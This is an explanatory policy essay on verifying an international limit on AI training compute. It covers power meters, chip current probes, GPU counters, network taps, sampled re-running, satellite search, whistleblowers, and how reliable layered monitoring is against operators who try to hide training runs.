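Kimpson and colleagues simulated sites without a large training run and set the threshold at about 0.91, the value that only 1 per cent of the recordings exceeded. Their example recording of inference scored 0.73.

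A simpler detector looks for a peak at one fixed frequency. The version that Kimpson and colleagues tested analyses 51-second segments, which gives frequency bins about 0.02 hertz wide. A steady line falls in one bin and stands out, but a line that wanders by 0.1 hertz spreads over about ten bins and is hard to distinguish from the background. This detector found 98 per cent of training runs when the line was steady, 59 per cent when it wandered by 0.1 hertz and 23 per cent at 0.4 hertz. Another standard test, which requires the cycle to keep its timing for the whole five minutes, never found more than 3 per cent of runs.

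The path-tracking detector found every run when the frequency wandered by up to 0.4 hertz, 99 per cent at 0.8 hertz and 96 per cent at 1.5 hertz, also with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A theoretical benchmark that used the exact average spectra of both kinds of site found every run, so a better detector could find at most four percentage points more.

### What the meter has to record

The meter can be fairly simple. It has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Detection was 94 per cent when readings were averaged over half a second, but only 32 per cent when they were averaged over a full second, because a one-second average covers both the high and the low part of a one-second cycle and so is nearly the same every time. Meters that filter out fast fluctuations before sampling need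 about 3.4 readings a second. The synchronised instruments that grid operators already use take 30 or more.

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high for a meter that runs all the time. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so an innocent site would set off the detector about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated training-free windows and find p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. The window then contributes a factor of

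1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The software multiplies these factors together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A typical training-free window has a p of 0.5 and contributes a factor of 0.7, which shrinks the product. A window with a p of 0.01 contributes 5. Two windows that each scored higher than all 5,000 comparisons would be enough for an alarm, because each contributes 35. At a site without a large training run, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the inspectors watch. This bound assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent, which might not hold at a real site. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, the test raised three alarms.

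Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising a run, assuming that the operator knew exactly how the detector worked. In 43 of 46 settings the detector found at least 95 per cent of the windows with training. One kind of disguise lowered detection substantially, and its most effective form hid training in 73 per cent of windows. Over a full day the combined test caught 87 per cent of these runs. But for 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up with time, so a month of monitoring would probably have missed them too.

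The disguise that most often escaped detection needed 93 per cent more computation than undisguised training to reach the same result, or 81 per cent more after Kimpson and colleagues tuned the settings. A second disguise needed 267 per cent more, and the test detected every run that used it within six hours. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a violator who uses 93 per cent more is about seven months behind one who doesn't. Kimpson and colleagues measured these figures on a model with only 30 million parameters, so they might be quite different for a large model.

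### Where the meter can be wrong

All these detection rates come from simulated power data. The simulated inference load is the weakest part, because Kimpson and colleagues modelled it themselves and have not checked it against measurements. At a real site, inspectors would have to set the detection threshold using recordings known to contain no training.

On a single A100, the cycle changed power draw by only about 0.4 per cent, because one chip has no others to wait for. That result doesn't settle whether a meter could detect training on many chips. The power swings that Dominion's operators saw in Virginia are better evidence that a strong rhythm can reach a meter outside a building, although nobody has shown that training caused them. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record real training on many chips with an external meter, but they don't yet have the equipment.

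Harmless loads can have a rhythm similar to that of training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several, including a scientific program that repeats a similar cycle, users' requests that arrive in regular waves, and an oscillation in the chips' own power controller. Even classifiers more elaborate than the path tracker labelled at least 97 per cent of these recordings as training. Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep a catalogue of known false signals from their instruments. Inspectors could compile one for each data centre if they had access to the equipment.

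Energy storage is a more serious difficulty, because the batteries that smooth a site's load for the grid also hide the cycle from a meter on the incoming cable. Inspectors could place a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or meter the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in the same rhythm to flatten the load. If the batteries are inside the server racks, the meters have to go there too.

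The detector also depends on the chips working in step, because otherwise there is no common cycle to follow. A run with a cycle slower than 0.3 hertz falls outside the searched band, though inspectors can search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

Even correctly detecting a training run would not prove a breach, because permitted and prohibited runs have the same cycle. Inspectors would still need to know what kind of work the chips did, how much they did, and whether the operator had declared it.

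### Sensors on single chips

Three studies measured the activity of individual chips or servers. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cable and sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of probe to check whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the counters built into Nvidia's chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities.

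| Sensor | Readings a second | Tested on | Result for undisguised work | Result for the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | 20 | Simulation | 96–100% of five-minute windows with training | 27% of windows, 87% of day-long runs |
| Probe that sorts work by type (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 10 million | One H200 | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
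| Probe that checks a declaration (Kimpson) | 200,000 | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows with training | At least 99.9%, for disguises not tuned against it |
| Built-in counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1 | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% of windows sorted correctly | 43–87% |

The probe is a coil that picks up the changing magnetic field around the cable of an H200, the successor to the H100. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. They trained a classifier on some of the models and tested it on the others. The most useful clue was a brief dip in the current at the end of each training cycle, when the chip updates the model's parameters, which it doesn't do during inference. The current dips because the speed of the memory limits the update, leaving the rest of the chip less active.

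Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the dip raised that figure. The classifier worked almost as well with one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, so cheaper instruments would probably be enough.

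Kimpson's method needs no examples of prohibited work. Inspectors first record the chip's current during each activity the operator has declared, including idling. A program learns from these recordings and raises an alarm when three of five successive windows look different. To avoid an alarm, an operator would have to make the current during training resemble that of declared work, not just make it look unlike training. In testing, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within 3 seconds. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes.

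The method relies on the first recordings being complete and uncorrupted. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time, so inspectors would notice the mistake. But when the recordings were corrupted, the monitor could miss hidden training. Inspectors can test for this by giving the monitor known training work, but the test exposes only some of the failures. They would therefore have to control the chip while making the recordings.

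The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with probes would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A real run occupies many chips at once, so inspectors could respond only when many chips raise alarms together. They could also fit probes to only a random sample of chips. If a run used a tenth of a site's chips, there would be a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one of 50 randomly placed probes was on a chip in the run, as long as the operator couldn't predict the probes' positions. Nobody has yet tested either arrangement on a cluster.

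Rahman and Tajdari's approach needs no new sensors, and they tested it on far more hardware, in 1,404 runs of 162 kinds of work. Their classifier was at least 99.4 per cent accurate even on chip models absent from its training data. One reason is that calculating the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much energy as just running the model on it. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training.

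Over five rounds, the researchers also invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier against them. After retraining, the classifier recognised every disguise it had seen. The lowest recognition rates, 43 to 87 per cent, were for new disguises designed by an attacker with a copy of the previous classifier. Disguised training on several chips was much easier to recognise, at 99.6 per cent or more, which is encouraging because any large run uses many chips.

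Software under the operator's control reads the counters, a weakness that the external probes avoid. Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that their result needs: nobody can alter the counters' readings, the chip signs each reading so that nobody can substitute old ones, and the monitoring program is genuine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that protection of this kind does not exist yet. A cloud company could use the counters today to find out whether its customers are training models, because the customers don't control them, but a government that distrusts the data centre's owner could not.

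### Recording the traffic between chips

Network taps are devices that copy the data passing through the cables between chips. In large-scale training, this traffic includes the corrections the chips must share in every cycle, so a tap, unlike a power meter, records part of the computation itself. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the devices and that a secure computer compare the recorded traffic with what the operator has declared.

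The host has to allow the inspectors' equipment onto its internal network, where the equipment could reveal valuable models and data. The recorded network traffic therefore has to be analysed on a small computing cluster that both sides trust, and neither side may take the recordings away. Baker and colleagues think states could fit simple taps to existing chips, but that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. The two main unsolved problems they list are how to build suitable taps and how to show from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran the declared work and nothing else.

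A simpler option is the limit on connections between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart propose. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a 10-megabit-per-second link to the outside. That link could carry about 200 thousand-word answers every second, but sending one full set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model would take 18 days. Inspectors need physical access to check the cables, but they don't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart expected the limit to require only minor changes to existing technology, which makes it one of the more practical proposals. It would not stop a training run small enough to fit on the 128 chips.

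They also describe attaching a secure processor to each chip, where it could check the chip's memory or control its connections. The processor would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. In 2024 they thought one version could be ready in less than two years and would fit existing chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed the taps and the tamper-proof enclosures as unsolved problems.

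### Re-running a sample of the work

The idea of checking a training run by repeating parts of it goes back to Shavit's 2023 paper, which combines a record inside the chip with one kept by the operator.

At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash, a short identifying code calculated from the copy. The operator keeps the copy, along with a transcript of the run that includes the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later choose chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask for the matching transcripts. They then check that the training described would have produced the copied values. A false transcript is very unlikely to pass this check, because millions or billions of numbers would have to match. The inspectors can work out from a genuine transcript how much computation the run used.

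Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, and small differences between machines would keep the result from matching exactly. Inspectors would therefore repeat only part of the run. The operator also won't want to hand over its data and model, so the check must not reveal them.

One incriminating chip is enough to expose a run, and Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors need to examine to find one. With one copy every ten days on average and a check for each 30-day period, the formula reduces to

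inspections a year = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − 0.95 × n ÷ C)

The number of chips that inspectors need to examine depends on how many are being monitored, how many the run would occupy for a year, and the desired probability of finding one from the run. This assumes a 95 per cent chance that a chip has made at least one copy of the model's weights in 30 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP occupies about 314 H100s for a year at full speed. If an operator has 100,000 chips, inspectors need to examine 771 a year for a 90 per cent chance of finding one from the run. This probability holds only for runs of at least twice the legal limit, because copies from the first half of such a run look the same as those from a legal run.

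For the 20.2 million H100-equivalents produced by the end of 2025, the formula gives about 150,000 inspections a year to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and about 1.5 million to enforce MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so these limits would require about 150 and 1,500 inspectors respectively. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Enforcing the lower limit would take more than five times as many, and the number would rise every year with the stock of chips.

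The host must run approved software on its chips, store transcripts of its most valuable work and let inspectors examine chips in person, though it could send the selected servers to a neutral site instead of admitting inspectors to the building. Many older chips lack the security features this requires. Shavit also found no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it is training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would not cover them. The newer classifiers could help check what those chips are doing.

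Baker and colleagues combine re-running with power measurements and call the method compute accounting. Inspectors repeat samples of the declared work on trusted machines to confirm that it took place. They then check whether all the declared work adds up to the total computation estimated from the site's sensors. Any gap could be hidden computation.

The check is loose if the inspectors have nothing except a power meter, because the energy used per operation varies a lot. On an A100, the second paper by Kimpson and colleagues reports costs from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the data. Even with 16-bit numbers alone, the cost varied between 1.10 and 2.19. The chip's idle power also varied, from 63 to 96 watts. Inspectors who know only the total have to allow for the declared work having been expensive, and that allowance leaves room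 for other work:

hidden operations ≤ (highest − lowest plausible energy for declared work and idling) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The chip's spare time also limits how much work can be hidden, and the smaller of the two limits applies. Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work as a fraction of what the chip could do in the same period in its declared number format. The fraction can exceed 1 because chips run faster in some formats than in others. In the worst case the limit is 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work exceeding the chip's whole declared capacity. This is a cautious upper limit that assumes everything favours the violator at once, but a schedule they constructed still hid work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity.

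Re-running the declared work rules out most of the possible hidden work, because inspectors can measure how much energy the declared work should have taken. With this and the other restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the fraction that could be hidden falls to 0.059. If the same figure held for a site with 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could still reach about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 33 days. Inspectors could therefore rule out a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP there, but not one at MIRI's limit. The measurements come from a single A100 and its own energy counter, so the figure for a whole site with an external meter could be higher or lower.

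Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that partial re-running requires computing infrastructure that both sides trust, which they called "a tall order", and that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues came to a similar view a year later, expecting that violators could probably get around both the external devices and the chips' built-in security features until researchers make substantial progress. Researchers still need to develop, among other things, small clusters that both sides can physically secure and tests that recognise code and data prepared to deceive the re-run. Baker and colleagues propose pilot projects with companies and government AI institutes, and contests in which experts try to defeat the prototypes. The experiments with single chips and simulated sites are an early part of this research.

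## Judging whether the whole system would catch a violation

Every method described so far would miss some violations, and so would the test-ban network. Before judging a monitoring system, governments have to decide how many violations they are willing to miss. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on this. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections would have settled cases where seismologists could not tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. No technical expert had calculated either number, and Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The negotiations failed, and the treaty the two states signed later that year left out underground tests.

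### What counts as good enough

The National Research Council describes the aim of monitoring a nuclear test ban as to "put potential violators at risk of detection", and supporters of a ban have not had to claim that monitors would find every test. The 2002 predecessor study concluded that the finished network would detect and identify explosions of at least 1 kiloton with high confidence if the tester did not try to evade detection. It found only two evasion techniques plausible, and concluded that monitors would have a significant chance of detecting either one except at very low yields. Smaller tests may go undetected, but weapons designers also learn less from them.

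A standard for AI would have to state how large an undeclared run the monitors must find, with what probability and how quickly. Nuclear states learned from more than 2,000 tests what a designer can learn from an explosion of a given size. Nobody has comparable experience with training runs, so MIRI set its limit a little below the best open models of 2025. The size that matters also changes. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, monitors who can find runs of 10²⁵ FLOP this year will have to find runs of 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year to do equally well. Daley adds that developers can now make a model more capable without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

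Governments would also have to decide whether they fear a rival's lead or the existence of a dangerous model anywhere. *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes an agreement in which the United States and China locate each other's chips and move them to sites that both can audit. The project's forecasters estimate that the two states could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who helped write the scenario. By those estimates, the system is good enough if the danger is a rival's lead.

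But 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that companies had produced by the end of 2025 is about 300,000. At 35 per cent of peak speed, those chips could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days. That run would be 300 times MIRI's limit, so the same system would fail badly at enforcing it.

The estimate of a decade also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve threefold each year, 300,000 chips could do as much after ten years as 59,000 times that many could do today, provided the hidden team learned the new methods. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once academic hardware can train a dangerous model, states that distrust each other can no longer make such a deal.

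### What each method finds at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten rated three remote methods at four sizes of site, first for owners who don't try to hide and then for owners who do. The top row of the table is calculated from the earlier assumptions about H100s.

| | 100 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 33 days | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
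| Satellite images, undisguised site | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite images, hidden site | No | No | No | Partly |
| Aircraft or drones, undisguised site | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft or drones, hidden site | No | No | No | Partly |
| Power records, undisguised site | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Power records, hidden site | No | No | No | Partly |

Without concealment, monitors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, while hidden sites of up to about 100,000 could escape them.

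The column for 1,000 chips matters most for MIRI's limit. In that column, only aircraft and power records succeed even partly, and both need cooperation from inside the suspect's country. Satellites don't need that cooperation, but they fail at that size even when the owner hides nothing.

The boundary at 10,000 is based on a single open-source analysis, Clymer's image classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one such study can show that sites of that size can be detected, but not that smaller ones are undetectable.

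Koopmanschap and Barten also consider what they call information gathering, which covers building permits, sales records, company documents and human sources. It can help with sites of any size, but a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer documents.

### One violator among ten thousand buildings

The ratings give little information about false alarms, which affect how much work a search creates. Based on Pilz and Heim's counts of data centres, a search for sites with 1,000 chips could plausibly cover 10,000 candidate buildings. If one of them contains a violation, a method that flags 90 per cent of violators and 1 per cent of innocent buildings will flag about 100 innocent sites. Each flagged site therefore has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the violator.

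The next table shows what happens when the monitors add a second method with the same error rates.

| Rule for sending inspectors | Innocent sites flagged | Chance of flagging the violator |
|---|---|---|
| One method alone | 100 | 90% |
| Both methods must agree, errors independent | 1 | 81% |
| Both must agree, but half of the first method's false alarms also set off the second | 50 | 81% |
| Either method is enough, errors independent | 199 | 99% |
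| Either method is enough, but both miss the same sites | 199 | 90% |

If the errors are independent and both methods must flag a site before inspectors visit, a flagged site has about an even chance of being the violator, but inspectors are more likely to miss a violation. If a flag from either method is enough, they miss fewer violations but visit twice as many innocent owners.

If both methods miss the same violations, most of these gains disappear. In the last row, the second method adds 99 wasted visits and finds nothing new. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, which is reasonable for an owner who isn't trying to hide. But hospitals and cold stores have both large cooling plants and steady loads, so the two methods will often raise the same false alarm. An owner who does want to hide will try to defeat both methods, so their misses will also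 tend to coincide. Nuclear test monitors have less of this problem, because an earthquake that resembles an explosion on a seismogram doesn't produce the radioactive xenon that a bomb does.

If a team of four spent two days at each of a hundred sites, the visits would take 800 inspector-days, or about a year's work for the team. Getting permission would be harder. The superpowers could not agree whether to allow three visits a year or seven, and some of the hundred buildings would be telephone exchanges or military sites whose owners had done nothing wrong.

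### Whether the alarm comes in time

A monitor who relied on images would also have to be quick. Suppose an undeclared site starts a 33-day run and a satellite passes every eight days, as the two Landsat satellites together do. On average the first pass comes on day 4, but clouds may hide the site. The dates below also assume that analysts need a week and that inspectors arrive six days after the request, as in the test-ban treaty.

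| Step | Half of passes clear | One pass in five clear |
|---|---|---|
| First usable image | Day 12 | Day 36 |
| Analysts finish | Day 19 | Day 43 |
| Inspectors arrive | Day 25 | Day 49 |
| Run ends | Day 33 | Day 33 |

On average, inspectors arrive eight days before the training run ends in good weather and 16 days after it ends in a cloudy region. Analysts who already suspect a site can cut some of the wait by buying archived satellite images or requesting new ones, as Epoch AI does for its database. A dispute over access would cause a much longer delay, and a state can still refuse inspectors, as North Korea did with the IAEA.

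A violator can also choose how long a run takes by choosing how many chips to use. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes just over three days, less than the average wait for the first satellite pass. With 1,000 it takes eleven months, which leaves plenty of time, but satellites do not find sites that small. Satellite images are therefore much better suited to finding undeclared capacity than to finding a run in progress. The 100-megawatt site in Ajman, for example, is due to open more than two years after construction began, so even a yearly search would find a building like that before its chips did any work. If the chips went into an existing building, there would be no construction to give this warning.

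An undeclared run is much easier to detect at a declared site, where inspectors' meters are already in place and may reveal it within a day.

Late detection leaves governments less time to react to AI training than to a nuclear test. A state that has tested a nuclear device still has to build and deploy weapons, while a developer can use a finished model the same day and copy it to other sites. Daley says that a system that finds a training run only after the model is in use provides "information, not a warning". He wants governments to agree in advance on a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious site, and on penalties that increase in steps, such as extra inspections or suspended market access. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address what should follow detection.

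### Insiders, spies and intercepted traffic

People who know about a hidden site can report it at any stage, including before it opens. MIRI's draft treaty relies mainly on intelligence that member states collect, with whistleblowers and short-notice inspections as additional checks. Scher and colleagues argue that people working on a secret project may fear what it could create, and that the possibility of being reported discourages cheating. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, but Baker and colleagues consider this unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

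A simple formula shows how strongly the number matters. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting the site within a year, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a report within a year is 87 per cent with 200 insiders and 18 per cent with 20. If the owner picks staff who are ten times less likely to talk, the chance with 200 insiders also falls to 18 per cent. At the original rate, the chance of a report from 200 insiders during a single 33-day run is about 17 per cent. Human sources therefore work best against large projects that take years to prepare, which are also the easiest to detect by satellite.

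Existing whistleblower programmes depend on laws that protect the informant. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared 83 million dollars for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. A government that runs a secret data centre can stop its staff from contacting anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, but inspectors can only interview people whose names they know. Banks could report unusual chip purchases, but this would help more against private buyers than against a state with its own banks.

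The wartime American project to build the atomic bomb offers some evidence about how well a state can keep such a secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* quotes the project's official history, which attributes secrecy less to the threat of punishment than to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. Security staff still recorded more than 1,500 leaks. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that in 1944 officials believed they had kept out foreign spies. But the Soviet Union had informants inside the project. This suggests that states are bad at judging whether their own secrets are safe, which should worry a violator. However, the bomb project employed more than 100,000 people, while a site with 1,000 chips might need only a few dozen, so it may be easier to keep secret.

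Enforcing a ban on certain kinds of research is a harder task. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that covert AI research will be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the data centres and chips have a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. It suggests that agencies start with the people most likely to do such work, and then use informants, intercepted communications and financial records of hiring or chip rental. As a precedent, it cites a 2004 British review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. That review also covered Iraq, where human sources had reported weapons that did not exist, so this method can produce false alarms too, and the consequences can be very serious.

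Intercepting a data centre's network traffic would add little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration, sound or radio noise from the equipment could help confirm a suspected underground site, but they work only from close by, so they cannot be used to search a whole country.

AI may change the value of all these sources. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap and flood the world with false information, which would make human agents more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where case officers will operate, which would make agents harder to run.

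### Whether the layers add up

Baker and colleagues are the most optimistic about combining methods. They propose six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. They think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and they treat satellite images only as a supplement. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology, so governments could reach an agreement without waiting for every device. Harack and colleagues estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years of serious effort. To do so, states would have to install special monitoring hardware in those data centres and build one data centre that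 both sides trust to analyse the results.

Koopmanschap and Barten accept much of this for chips that inspectors have already located, but they doubt it holds for the rest. If monitors cannot find hidden sites, they write, the system covers only "the compute that actors choose to show".

Their objection has some force against the six layers. Nobody can attach a network tap or a power meter to a chip they haven't located, and many older chips lack built-in security features. That leaves only the three layers that depend on people for detecting a hidden stock of old chips. If each layer independently had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a site, six layers together would have an 88 per cent chance and three would have a 66 per cent chance. But if all three failed together because the site's staff were loyal and isolated, the chance would stay at 30 per cent. Wasil and colleagues compare layered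 methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another, but this works only if the holes are in different places.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues consider only violations that use thousands of chips for several months, so their optimism doesn't extend to 1,000 chips running for 33 days. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on finding secret sites. The main remaining dispute is whether chip records and informants can make up for what sensors miss. Chip records can't yet do so for a small site, because about a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for.

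Koopmanschap and Barten's statement that hidden sites cannot be ruled out "with full confidence" also sets a higher bar than the test-ban debate did. A government can ask how much a fruitless search should reassure it:

remaining suspicion = (s × m) ÷ (s × m + 1 − s)

Suppose that a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden site. If the monitoring system misses one hidden site in five and finds nothing, that probability falls to about 5 per cent. If the system misses seven in ten, it falls only to about 15 per cent. A 5 per cent chance might be low enough for a government that fears losing a lead and could catch up, but one that fears a single dangerous model would probably find neither figure reassuring.

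The formula leaves out a drawback of adding layers to reduce m. Daley describes how monitoring can undermine itself. Records that show whether a site obeys a limit also reveal how fast a state can bring chips into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better software, including AI, extracts more information from the same records, so the inspected state restricts access. Opponents of the agreement then cite the added uncertainty as a reason to demand more access. In the test-ban debate, opponents made this kind of argument about muffled explosions, which were technically possible, by assuming the conditions that most favoured the tester.

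Daley mainly proposes designing instruments that report compliance and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected state check what they collect. Researchers have tried this only in a few limited tasks, and nobody has shown that it works across a whole agreement against a hostile state. He also wants American and Chinese experts to test the methods together before their governments commit to positions, as an international Group of Scientific Experts did for the nuclear test ban over two decades. If the computation needed to train a model to a given ability kept falling threefold a year for 20 years, monitors would have to find a training run about 3.5 billion times smaller.
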